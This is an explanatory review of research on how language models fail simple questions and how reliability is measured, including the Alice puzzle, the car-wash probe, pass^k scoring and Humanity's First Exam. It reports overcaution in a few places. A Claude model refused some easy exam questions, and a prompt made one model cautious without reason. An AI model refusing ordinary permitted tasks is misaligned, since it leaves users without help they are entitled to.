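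Mancoridis and colleagues report "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would represent guessing, since a model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to read. The post then halves all three rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled only the classification results, so the error rates for generating and editing are 40%.

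The post's other objections are more serious. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people, and the study has no human baseline to test this. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correct classifications to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model with 90% accuracy on each question would get all ten right just 35% of the time.

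Some of the items are not simple either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a page that shows individual questions and answers, includes a question based on a Reddit post by a woman whose husband won't try the cake she baked. The task is to add a line of dialogue showing clearly that the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue things one has made, is absent. No model succeeded, but many people who can define the effect might fail too.

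The grading also looks doubtful in places. Another item asks for a change that makes a game symmetric, meaning that swapping the players leaves the payoffs the same. The graders accepted GPT-4o's answer, which gave both players 3 points if they both dress up for a date, 5 if both dress down, and −10 if they differ. They marked Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer wrong, though it differed only in using 2 in place of 3 and is just as symmetric.

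Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own examples, a test that needs no outside answer key. Halving the paper's doubled scores gives contradiction rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, so these contradictions may be largely a weakness of older models. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in a third test, where models wrote and answered questions related to an MMLU item they had got right, then graded the answers. Its grades were wrong or inconsistent 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

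*PotARCin* (2026) extends the idea to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how to transform a grid of coloured squares. Five models had to write the rule as a program and also apply it in other ways, such as judging whether an example follows it. On one set of puzzles, when a model's program was right but another of its responses was wrong, the response agreed with the program 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected, since a wrong response will rarely match a correct program. But the result shows that most of these errors did not come from faithfully applying a subtly different rule. The objection about memorised definitions does not apply here, because each rule was new to the model.

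### Solving a problem and grading a solution

In one case from Mancoridis and colleagues' third test, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer when it had to grade it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap between producing a solution and evaluating one in current models, and compared them with humans.

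A model that grades a solution can take a short cut by solving the problem itself and checking whether the answers match. To block this, Sun and colleagues made solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. They did so in four ways:

- They deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on a number that appears from nowhere.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They removed an essential step.
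- They had a model write a circular argument, which assumes the answer it should derive.

The problems came mostly from GSM8K and MATH. Nine models, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solved the original problems. They also graded solutions on a scale of 0 to 3 after seeing six graded examples. A grade counted as an error if it gave full marks to a faulty solution or less than full marks to a sound one. In a separate experiment, 195 American adults did the same tasks.

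| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grade a faulty solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grade a faulty solution with the right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, o1 scored lowest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%. People were only about six points worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems. The gap was at least 11 points even for Claude Fable 5, though it still graded more accurately than the average participant. The comparison favors people somewhat, because they were given only GSM8K problems, and the models did worse on the harder MATH problems.

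Some of the models' apparent errors are debatable. All the models did poorly when a step was missing, but people were close to chance on those solutions too. How much a solution may leave out depends partly on convention, although the instructions said to deduct marks for missing steps. One circular solution, to a problem about 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks, cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that the student never wrote. The mark is partly defensible because the solution does mention, indirectly, that 20 and its double make 60. The shuffled solutions are better evidence of failure, because steps in the wrong order are plainly wrong and some models had little trouble spotting them.

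Sun and colleagues also found that a correct final answer helps faulty reasoning get accepted. In tests on four open models, they took faulty solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one without changing the reasoning. The verdict changed in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. Replacing only the model's internal activity at the position of the answer had a similar effect. The correct answer can't be the only cause, since one of the models still accepted about half of the solutions after the answer was made wrong. They suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers produces this bias, but they did not test that.

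The gap between finding an answer and judging an argument matters most when someone wants a model claimed to be expert-level to mark students' work or review a paper. A high exam score is evidence that the model can find the answer, but a reviewer often has to judge whether the reasoning holds up when the conclusion is true.

### When a hard task requires the simple one

All these tests assume that the hard task can't be done without the simple skill. People who set exams make the same assumption when they place questions and test-takers on a single scale. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes that a test is evidence of a particular mechanism only if a system without that mechanism would fail it. Many hard questions don't meet this condition, because a system can reach the answer without using the simple skill.

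The most obvious way for a model to answer a hard question without having the skill is to recall the solution. It can recite the proof that 13, 15 and 17 chameleons never become one colour without being able to reason about the puzzle. Even a correct answer to the trivial version may come from the memorised solution. o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all turn maroon, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones could pair off.

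Multiple-choice options can also let a solver answer the hard question without the skill that the simpler one tests. In the GPQA question about two short-lived quantum states, only the largest of the four energy differences exceeds the spread of energies. A solver who knows only that a bigger difference is easier to detect can pick it without estimating the spread. The hard question therefore doesn't require knowing whether a shorter lifetime means a wider spread, which is what the natural simpler question would test.

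A solver can answer the hard question without answering the simple one, even when the simple one looks like a necessary step. In ConsisEval's example, the hard question asks for the number of windows and the simple question asks for the total number of bedrooms. One can multiply three bedrooms by two windows to get six windows per house, then double that to get the right answer, 12, without ever finding the total number of bedrooms. Both questions still use the same skill, multiplication.

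Step counts are an even weaker guide to whether one task requires the skill used in another. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11. The shorter puzzle is not a simpler version of the longer one, because the two have different rules and a solver can learn the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi without learning how to solve river crossings.

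A tester can check whether the hard question really depends on the simple one by changing the part of the hard question that the simple one covers. If each house has five bedrooms instead of three, the number of windows should rise from 12 to 20. A model that reliably adjusts its answers to such changes is at least using the number rather than recalling an answer. Requiring a free-form answer prevents the model from using multiple-choice options to find the answer, and writing new questions makes it less likely that the model has memorized them. Testers can also give the pairs to people. If many pass the hard question but fail the simple one, the simple question is badly written or the hard one doesn't require the skill it tests.

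The result of that check determines how to interpret a repeated failure on the simple question. If the hard item requires the simple step, a model that keeps solving the hard item must be able to carry out that step, and something about the simple question, such as its wording or its resemblance to a famous puzzle, is preventing it from doing so. If the hard item can be solved another way, success on it is not evidence of the simple skill, and the model may lack that skill.

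## Simple questions aimed at a suspected weakness

In a targeted probe, the tester suspects that models go wrong in a particular way and writes a simple question to find out. The skill it tests doesn't have to be part of any hard question, unlike in a paired test, where the tester starts with a hard question and looks for the simple skill inside it.

A tester who suspects that models forget to count the person speaking could ask, "I'm having dinner with my two sisters and a friend. How many chairs do we need?" The answer is four. Such a question should require as few other skills as possible, and this one requires only a sum that any current model can do.

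The tester then writes a control, a nearly identical question without the trap. "My two sisters and a friend are having dinner. How many chairs do they need?" has the answer three. The two answers together narrow down what the model is doing:

| Answer to the probe | Answer to the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The model keeps track of who is at the table |
| 3 | 3 | It leaves out the speaker, as the tester suspected |
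| 4 | 4 | It adds one person out of habit, so its correct answer to the probe was luck |
| 3 | 4 | It has some other problem, or the questions are unclear |

People who haven't seen the answers should also answer both questions, because a question that seems obvious to its writer may confuse everyone else. Finally, the tester changes the names, numbers and setting (cinema tickets instead of chairs, for example) and asks each version several times. If the model fails only one version, that version's wording is the more likely cause. Most of the best-known probes skip at least one of these steps.

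### The Alice problem

If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. This puzzle first appeared in the 2024 study *Alice in Wonderland*, and Nezhurina and colleagues published an extended version of the study in January 2026.

They made four versions of the question by changing the numbers of brothers and sisters, never going above seven, and gave each model at least 30 attempts at every version. Of the ordinary models of 2024, GPT-4o did best with 59% correct, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%. Most of the others scored below 40%, and many never answered correctly.

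The averages don't show how much accuracy differed between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. It made 60 attempts at each, so if its true success rate were 50%, the measured rate would usually be within about 13 points of that. Changing three brothers to four doesn't make the puzzle harder for a person, and a model that understood the puzzle should have done about equally well on all four versions.

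Three controls kept the same family but changed the question to how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that nearly always failed the original did well on all three. The last control has the same answer as the original and requires the same addition. The models could therefore do the arithmetic and identify Alice as a girl, but they often failed to count her when the question was about her brother's sisters.

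The controls don't explain why success depended on the numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models didn't recognise the same problem in each version. A model can also get the right answer by coincidence. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers will correctly answer three. Nezhurina and colleagues found some similar lucky answers among the weaker models and corrected the scores after reading the responses. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing numbers for which the correct method and each likely mistake give different answers.

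Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public. The model was nearly always right on the original and on a version that replaced Alice with Bob, but it did much worse on a version with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. To test whether training on the original puzzle could cause this gap, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it. The small model's accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most versions of the original, but it still did badly on the version with both children. The experiment shows that such training can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude's case.

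For reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used newer puzzles that were less likely to have leaked. One replaces the brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones, but most still had large swings between versions. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, which averaged above 70% on the newer puzzles with only small swings. The scores on the friends puzzle bear directly on what an expert-level exam can predict:

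| Model | GPQA Diamond | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 62.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 65.2% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.8% |

The first four models score within about five points of each other on graduate-level science, but their puzzle scores range from almost zero to 70%. The 0.3% looks more like a consistent misreading than a series of separate mistakes. Either way, nobody could have predicted it from the exam score. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's top models score about 30 points higher on GPQA Diamond, so the table doesn't show how they would do on the puzzle.

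Nezhurina and colleagues assume that adults, and arguably even children, find the Alice puzzle easy. That may well be true, but people found another famous probe harder than had been assumed.

### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In mid-February 2026, a question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

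Four days later, Wunderlich reported a larger test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. The article comes from Opper, a company that sells software for using AI models, and ends by recommending one of its products as a remedy for such failures. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked every model ten more times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 were wrong every time.

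The written reasons showed that some models reached the correct answer by accident. Two models from the search company Perplexity correctly chose to drive, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. One of the two, Sonar, repeated this argument in all ten later tries but recommended walking each time.

Wunderlich also had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two buttons, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven models did better. GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, did about as well as people.

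Some of the people who chose to walk probably made the same mistake as the models, though others may have answered without reading the question. If everyone who read the question got it right and the rest chose at random, 57% of the participants must have chosen at random, which seems high. A control question in the same format, such as whether to walk or drive to a shop 50 metres away to buy milk, would have helped to measure carelessness. Without one, 71.5% is a rough guide to how people do when they answer quickly, and is probably too low for people who stop to think.

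The human result shows that the popular claim that anybody can answer this question is false. Still, most people got it right, so the 33 models that failed every time did worse than most people.

### Changing the distance and the errand

Wunderlich's test had no control, so it can't distinguish a model that thought about the car from one that just tends to recommend driving. Li and colleagues, whose study first appeared in March 2026, dealt with this by changing the distance and the purpose of the trip. For seven open models, they calculated

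s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did this at 14 distances, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop.

As with the trip to the petrol station, the need for the car shifted the answer without deciding it. The result was close to

s(car wash) = s(coffee shop) + δ

where δ is a negative number that stays roughly the same at all distances. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. When the car wash was close, the short distance usually outweighed the errand. Six of the seven models recommended walking to the car wash until it was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

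The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance because its initial preference for walking was weak. For coffee 10 metres away, its s was only 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 for walking. Its δ averaged −2.5, which lowers s to about −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. The other models shifted towards driving by a similar or greater amount, but they started with a stronger preference for walking.

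Li and colleagues also hid or changed parts of the question. When they hid or changed the distance, every model moved toward driving. Doing the same to the purpose of the trip had smaller effects that went in different directions, even though the purpose determines the answer.

These models could not reason before answering, because the calculation uses the probability of an immediate answer. That probably makes them look worse than they would in normal use, though not in every case. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings that Li and colleagues tried at 100 metres, but when it had to write a reason in Wunderlich's test, it chose to drive in only one of ten tries. Probe results depend on the test conditions as much as exam scores do.

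For closed models, Li and colleagues used their 100 pairs of scenarios with and without a hidden condition. They scored each model by its selectivity:

S = P(cautious choice | condition applies) − P(cautious choice | condition absent)

The "cautious choice" is the one that respects the condition, such as driving to the car wash. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always makes the cautious choice answers correctly whenever the condition applies, but it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

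| Model | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

These results are for models as they stood in July 2026 and don't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, and the other nine models tested did worse. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, then used the same ratings as the baseline.

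On average, the ten models still did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. They made the right choice 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of hidden condition, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or a tool that can't do the job. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on the car-wash type, but two of the models had almost no trouble with any type.

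Telling models to think harder helped little. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions, including one to list the conditions necessary for the goal, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the main object or place was missing, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.31. The model became much more cautious when there was no reason to be. A test without controls would have missed this, because the model's accuracy when the condition applied barely changed.

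Controls also need careful grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers after telling it about the hidden condition, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in scenarios where that condition was absent. When given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes in 480 cases.

### SimpleBench and other collections

A single probe can't show how common simple failures are, so some testers collect hundreds of probes. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Each has six options, and the score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The standard prompt tells the model to pick "the most realistic answer", which is a small hint that the obvious calculation may give the wrong answer.

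In 2024, the best score on SimpleBench was 41.7%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. By November 2025, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview first with 76.4%, ahead of GPT-5 Pro with 61.6%. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko.

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. According to the benchmark's website, this is higher than every tested model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%. That is out of date if the newest scores are right. In those scores, Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 86.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%. They come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company that copied the leaderboard on 8 September and later marked the figures as unverified.

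Neither Fable 5's small deficit nor Fable 5.1's small lead means much, because the baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points, so the true human average could plausibly be from 79% to 89%. It could fall outside that range if the nine people were unusual. The safest reading is that the best models now do about as well as ordinary people on these questions, while the best models two years earlier scored half as well.

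GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 and one of the weakest tested, scored 10.7%, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. A model that simply didn't understand the questions should have done about as well as chance, so the traps probably led it to wrong answers.

*BrainBench* aims to show which traps catch models. It has five questions for each of 20 types of trap. One question asks whether to google the solution or call the provider when the internet connection is down. Of the eight Claude and GPT models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o did worst, at 39.7%. The models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because such puzzles are common online, but 40% on questions about what someone can see from a given position.

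With only five questions of each type, *BrainBench* can't support firm conclusions about any one type. GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics fell by 26.7 points with extended thinking, which *BrainBench* takes as a sign that models can overthink. The paper describes ten attempts at each question, but the published totals fit three, in which case the drop amounts to four answers out of 15. *BrainBench* also has no human baseline and assumes that the questions are trivially easy.

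Other collections go beyond text. Students in an AI course supplied 235 tasks for one of them, ranging from editing a string of characters to drawing a dog with five legs. No model was best at every type of task, and there were some tasks that no model solved.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Scores on such collections are a poor measure of how often models fail in everyday use, because testers usually pick questions that models tend to get wrong. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* uses 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. A program wrote candidate questions and tried them on a strong model. If the model noticed the problem, the program made it harder to notice and tried again. The final set includes up to five versions of each scenario, favoring those that caused the worst failures.

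On these questions, Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5%. The researchers caution that they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are.

Selecting only the questions a model has failed can greatly lower its score. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 simple questions on a model that always fails 20 of them and slips at random on 3% of the rest. The model will miss about 49 and score 95%. If the tester publishes only those 49 and runs the same model on them again, it will score about 58%. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the second would think that the model fails almost half of all simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues, who built *Humanity's First Exam*, also looked for questions on which a failure would be surprising. Testers can reduce the confusion by reporting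 how many questions they tried and rejected.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the selection. On the impossible tasks, a model failed if it mentioned the problem but helped anyway. GPT-5.5 did this on 21.7% of the questions. If those replies counted as successes, its score would rise from 45.5% to about 67%. The strict rule makes sense if the user would follow the plan without noticing the warning, but a user who read the whole reply would know what was wrong.

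Selection favours ambiguous questions as well as those with wrong answer keys. One *BrainBench* question is about someone whose boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore. The official answer is to sail there, but a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail, and a sensible owner might walk over and ask first. All eight models got the same three of the 100 questions wrong every time. Those questions may reveal a shared weakness, or they may have bad answer keys, like the river crossing puzzles that had no solution. Giving them to a few dozen people would probably show which.

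Li and colleagues checked this more carefully than most. Five people rated every version of each scenario, and two others checked that the edit had changed only the intended fact. They kept 100 of 141 candidates and dropped the rest for various reasons, including unnatural wording. Even so, the losses suggest that a good share of the "obvious" questions in less carefully checked collections would fail the same checks.

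A successful probe also tends to become well known, and later models can then learn the answer. The car wash question has circulated widely online since February 2026, so a new model may get it right only because the answer was in its training data. The Alice study shows how to check for this by testing the same weakness in a different setting. One of Li and colleagues' scenarios involves going across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the ten models they tested gave the correct answer, to drive, only 46% of the time. If a newer model recommends driving to the car wash but walking to the tyre shop, it has learned the answer to one question and still has the weakness.

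## Repeating simple questions to measure reliability

GPT-5 recommended driving to the car wash in seven tries out of ten, so a tester who asked it only once would probably have recorded a success. Rarer failures are even easier to miss. If a model gets a question wrong 2% of the time, asking six times gives an 11% chance of seeing the failure. A tester who wants a 95% chance has to ask 149 times.

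A long exam with one attempt per question can give a good estimate of a model's average error rate, though it can't separate repeatable errors from occasional slips. Users can catch many slips by asking again, but this doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### pass@k and pass^k

The probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct is pass@k, and the probability that all k are correct is pass^k. To estimate them, a tester makes n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and works out what would happen if someone picked k of the n attempts at random:

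pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

Suppose a model is right in five of six attempts and k is 4. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the attempts include at least three correct ones. There are 15 ways to pick four attempts out of six, and all four are correct in five of them, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

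| Correct out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Six attempts give only a rough estimate for any one question, but the errors largely cancel out when a tester averages over hundreds of questions.

Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as a proof checker can. Someone who acts on every answer without checking it needs a high pass^k, which is much harder to achieve. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 0.98^16, or 72%, chance of getting 16 independent attempts right. The same calculation applies to an agent that needs 16 correct steps in a row. If the errors all fall on the same questions, however, the model will pass 98% of the questions no matter how often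 the tester repeats them.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, also measures agreement, the share of cases in which all k attempts give the same verdict, right or wrong. Subtracting pass^k from agreement gives the share of cases in which the model repeats the same error. A user who treats consistent answers as reliable would miss these errors.

### How Humanity's First Exam works

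Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026 to measure pass^k on easy questions. They began with social media posts about new models' elementary mistakes, and also used public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. They put together 500 trial questions from these sources and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or reordering a string of letters.

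They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd for a leading model. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. This produced 321 seeds.

For each seed, the team wrote four variants by changing names, clauses or picture details while keeping the task about as hard. In one family, the questions ask for the colours of certain letters, such as the third letter of each word in a neon sign or every vowel in a phrase. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven. The team couldn't find enough such variants for six seeds, which left 315 families of five questions.

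Four people tried each seed, and the team kept the 251 families in which at least three of them solved it. The team then checked the questions and answers by hand and removed 115 of these families, nearly half, because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Finally, it dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left an exam of 544 questions, with one seed and three variants per family.

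Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times, without tools. The main score is the probability that a model gets 16 attempts right, four at each question in a family:

family pass^4 = product of the four questions' pass^4 values

This is a demanding standard. A model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a family right scores only 33% on that family.

### How reliable the models are

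The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. They averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts at a family had to succeed, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
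| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts but by 29.4 points on the family score. Some widening of the gap is inevitable over 16 attempts. The margin of error on the family scores is four to eight points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

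The table also shows whether each model's errors were consistent or erratic. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the families, but would have passed only about 70% if its errors had fallen at random. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, so its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much more erratic, with a 31-point gap between its pass@4 and pass^4. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts, and the other half from questions that it answered correctly only some of the time.

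Kelly and colleagues argue that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability, since the best models succeed at least once in nearly every family of questions. This is weak evidence, because a model needs only one correct answer in 16 attempts across four different questions. GPT-6.2 Astra failed all four tries on about 2% of the questions. It may have the ability those questions require, but a correct answer to another question in the same family doesn't prove it.

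Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three questions had 11 failures combined. The team had checked that variant by hand, but the human raters answered only the seed questions, so there is no human score to show whether people also find it harder.

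### What the models get wrong

About 95% of the 5,823 failed attempts were wrong answers, and nearly all the rest were refusals or replies that reached the output limit. To find the causes, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer for each question that a model had failed. It attributed 73% of these wrong answers to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). In 40% of the cases, the model was close, either off by one or wrong about a single element.

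Some of the mistakes Claude Fable 5.2 labelled were its own, and the team only spot-checked the labels. But Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of perception errors at 72%. That share also depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which come with a picture. Comparing scores separately for text and picture questions avoids this problem. The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text questions and 64% to 89% on questions with pictures.

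Reasoning effort also affected scores on text tasks much more than on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon ran at low instead of high effort, its family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Across the 18 models, more effort raised the average score by 29.7 points on logical deduction and by 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. GPT-6.2 Sol did slightly better on vision at low effort.

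People and models found different questions hard. People did best on vision seeds (84%) and worst on mathematical ones (76%), while the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. Across 19 skills, the Spearman correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds and the model figures cover only the final 136. However, the five models on the original panel showed the same order of accuracy on all 315.

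### Limits of the exam

These error rates don't apply to everyday questions, because every seed and variant had made at least one model fail. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had collected the questions, so nobody chose the questions to make those models fail, but newer models may share weaknesses with older ones. Selecting questions this way makes comparisons with the panel models unfair. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, had a family score of 51.7%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't, scored only 54.2%, so selection alone can't explain the rise to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

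The exam counts refusals as failures, which matters only for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of attempts, and counting its refusals and cut-off replies as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The 63.0% score fairly measures the product's reliability, but not the model's ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them might be right. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that would be about two of its 73 wrong answers, too few to change the result much. The review didn't cover answers marked right, so it couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

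### Would people pass 16 attempts?

Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the seed questions, with one attempt per person and no calculators or other tools. People were right 90.8% of the time on the final 136 seeds. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team had removed seeds that two or more of the same raters got wrong. The average on all 315 candidate seeds was 80.3%. A reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to the raters rather than the questions. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

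Nobody has tested people on all 16 attempts, but the 90.8% allows some estimates. If every attempt were independent, people would pass about 21% of the families, roughly the level of the weakest models. If people who solved a question once always solved it again, and only the four questions were independent, they would pass 68%. People can't average more than 90.8% under the same conditions, because passing a family requires getting the seed right on the first try.

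The truth is probably in between. The people Studdiford and Lupyan retested repeated their answers with only moderate consistency, so human errors, like the models', seem to be partly random and partly repeatable. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is slightly above the human ceiling, but the margin of error extends below that ceiling. The best model is therefore probably at least as reliable on these questions as a typical person working with pen and paper.

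Testing people differently could change that comparison. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the first condition and only six in the second. The raters for *Humanity's First Exam* also worked at their own pace, which is the fairer comparison. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues examined, 52 have no human baseline and only one of the others mentions a time limit, so readers usually can't judge whether the comparison is fair.

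### Platinum benchmarks

Older tests can also reveal rare failures, but only after someone has removed the faulty questions. By early 2025, many researchers considered benchmarks such as GSM8K solved because they assumed the few remaining errors came from faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 15 benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, such as a GSM8K problem that mentions ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in another. They call the corrected sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

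The assumption was partly right. After cleaning, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another set of school arithmetic problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, so about half of the GSM8K errors were real. Cleaning made little difference to high school mathematics (20.5 to 19.5) or to the Winograd questions about what a pronoun refers to (16.6 to 15.0). In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, and most models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

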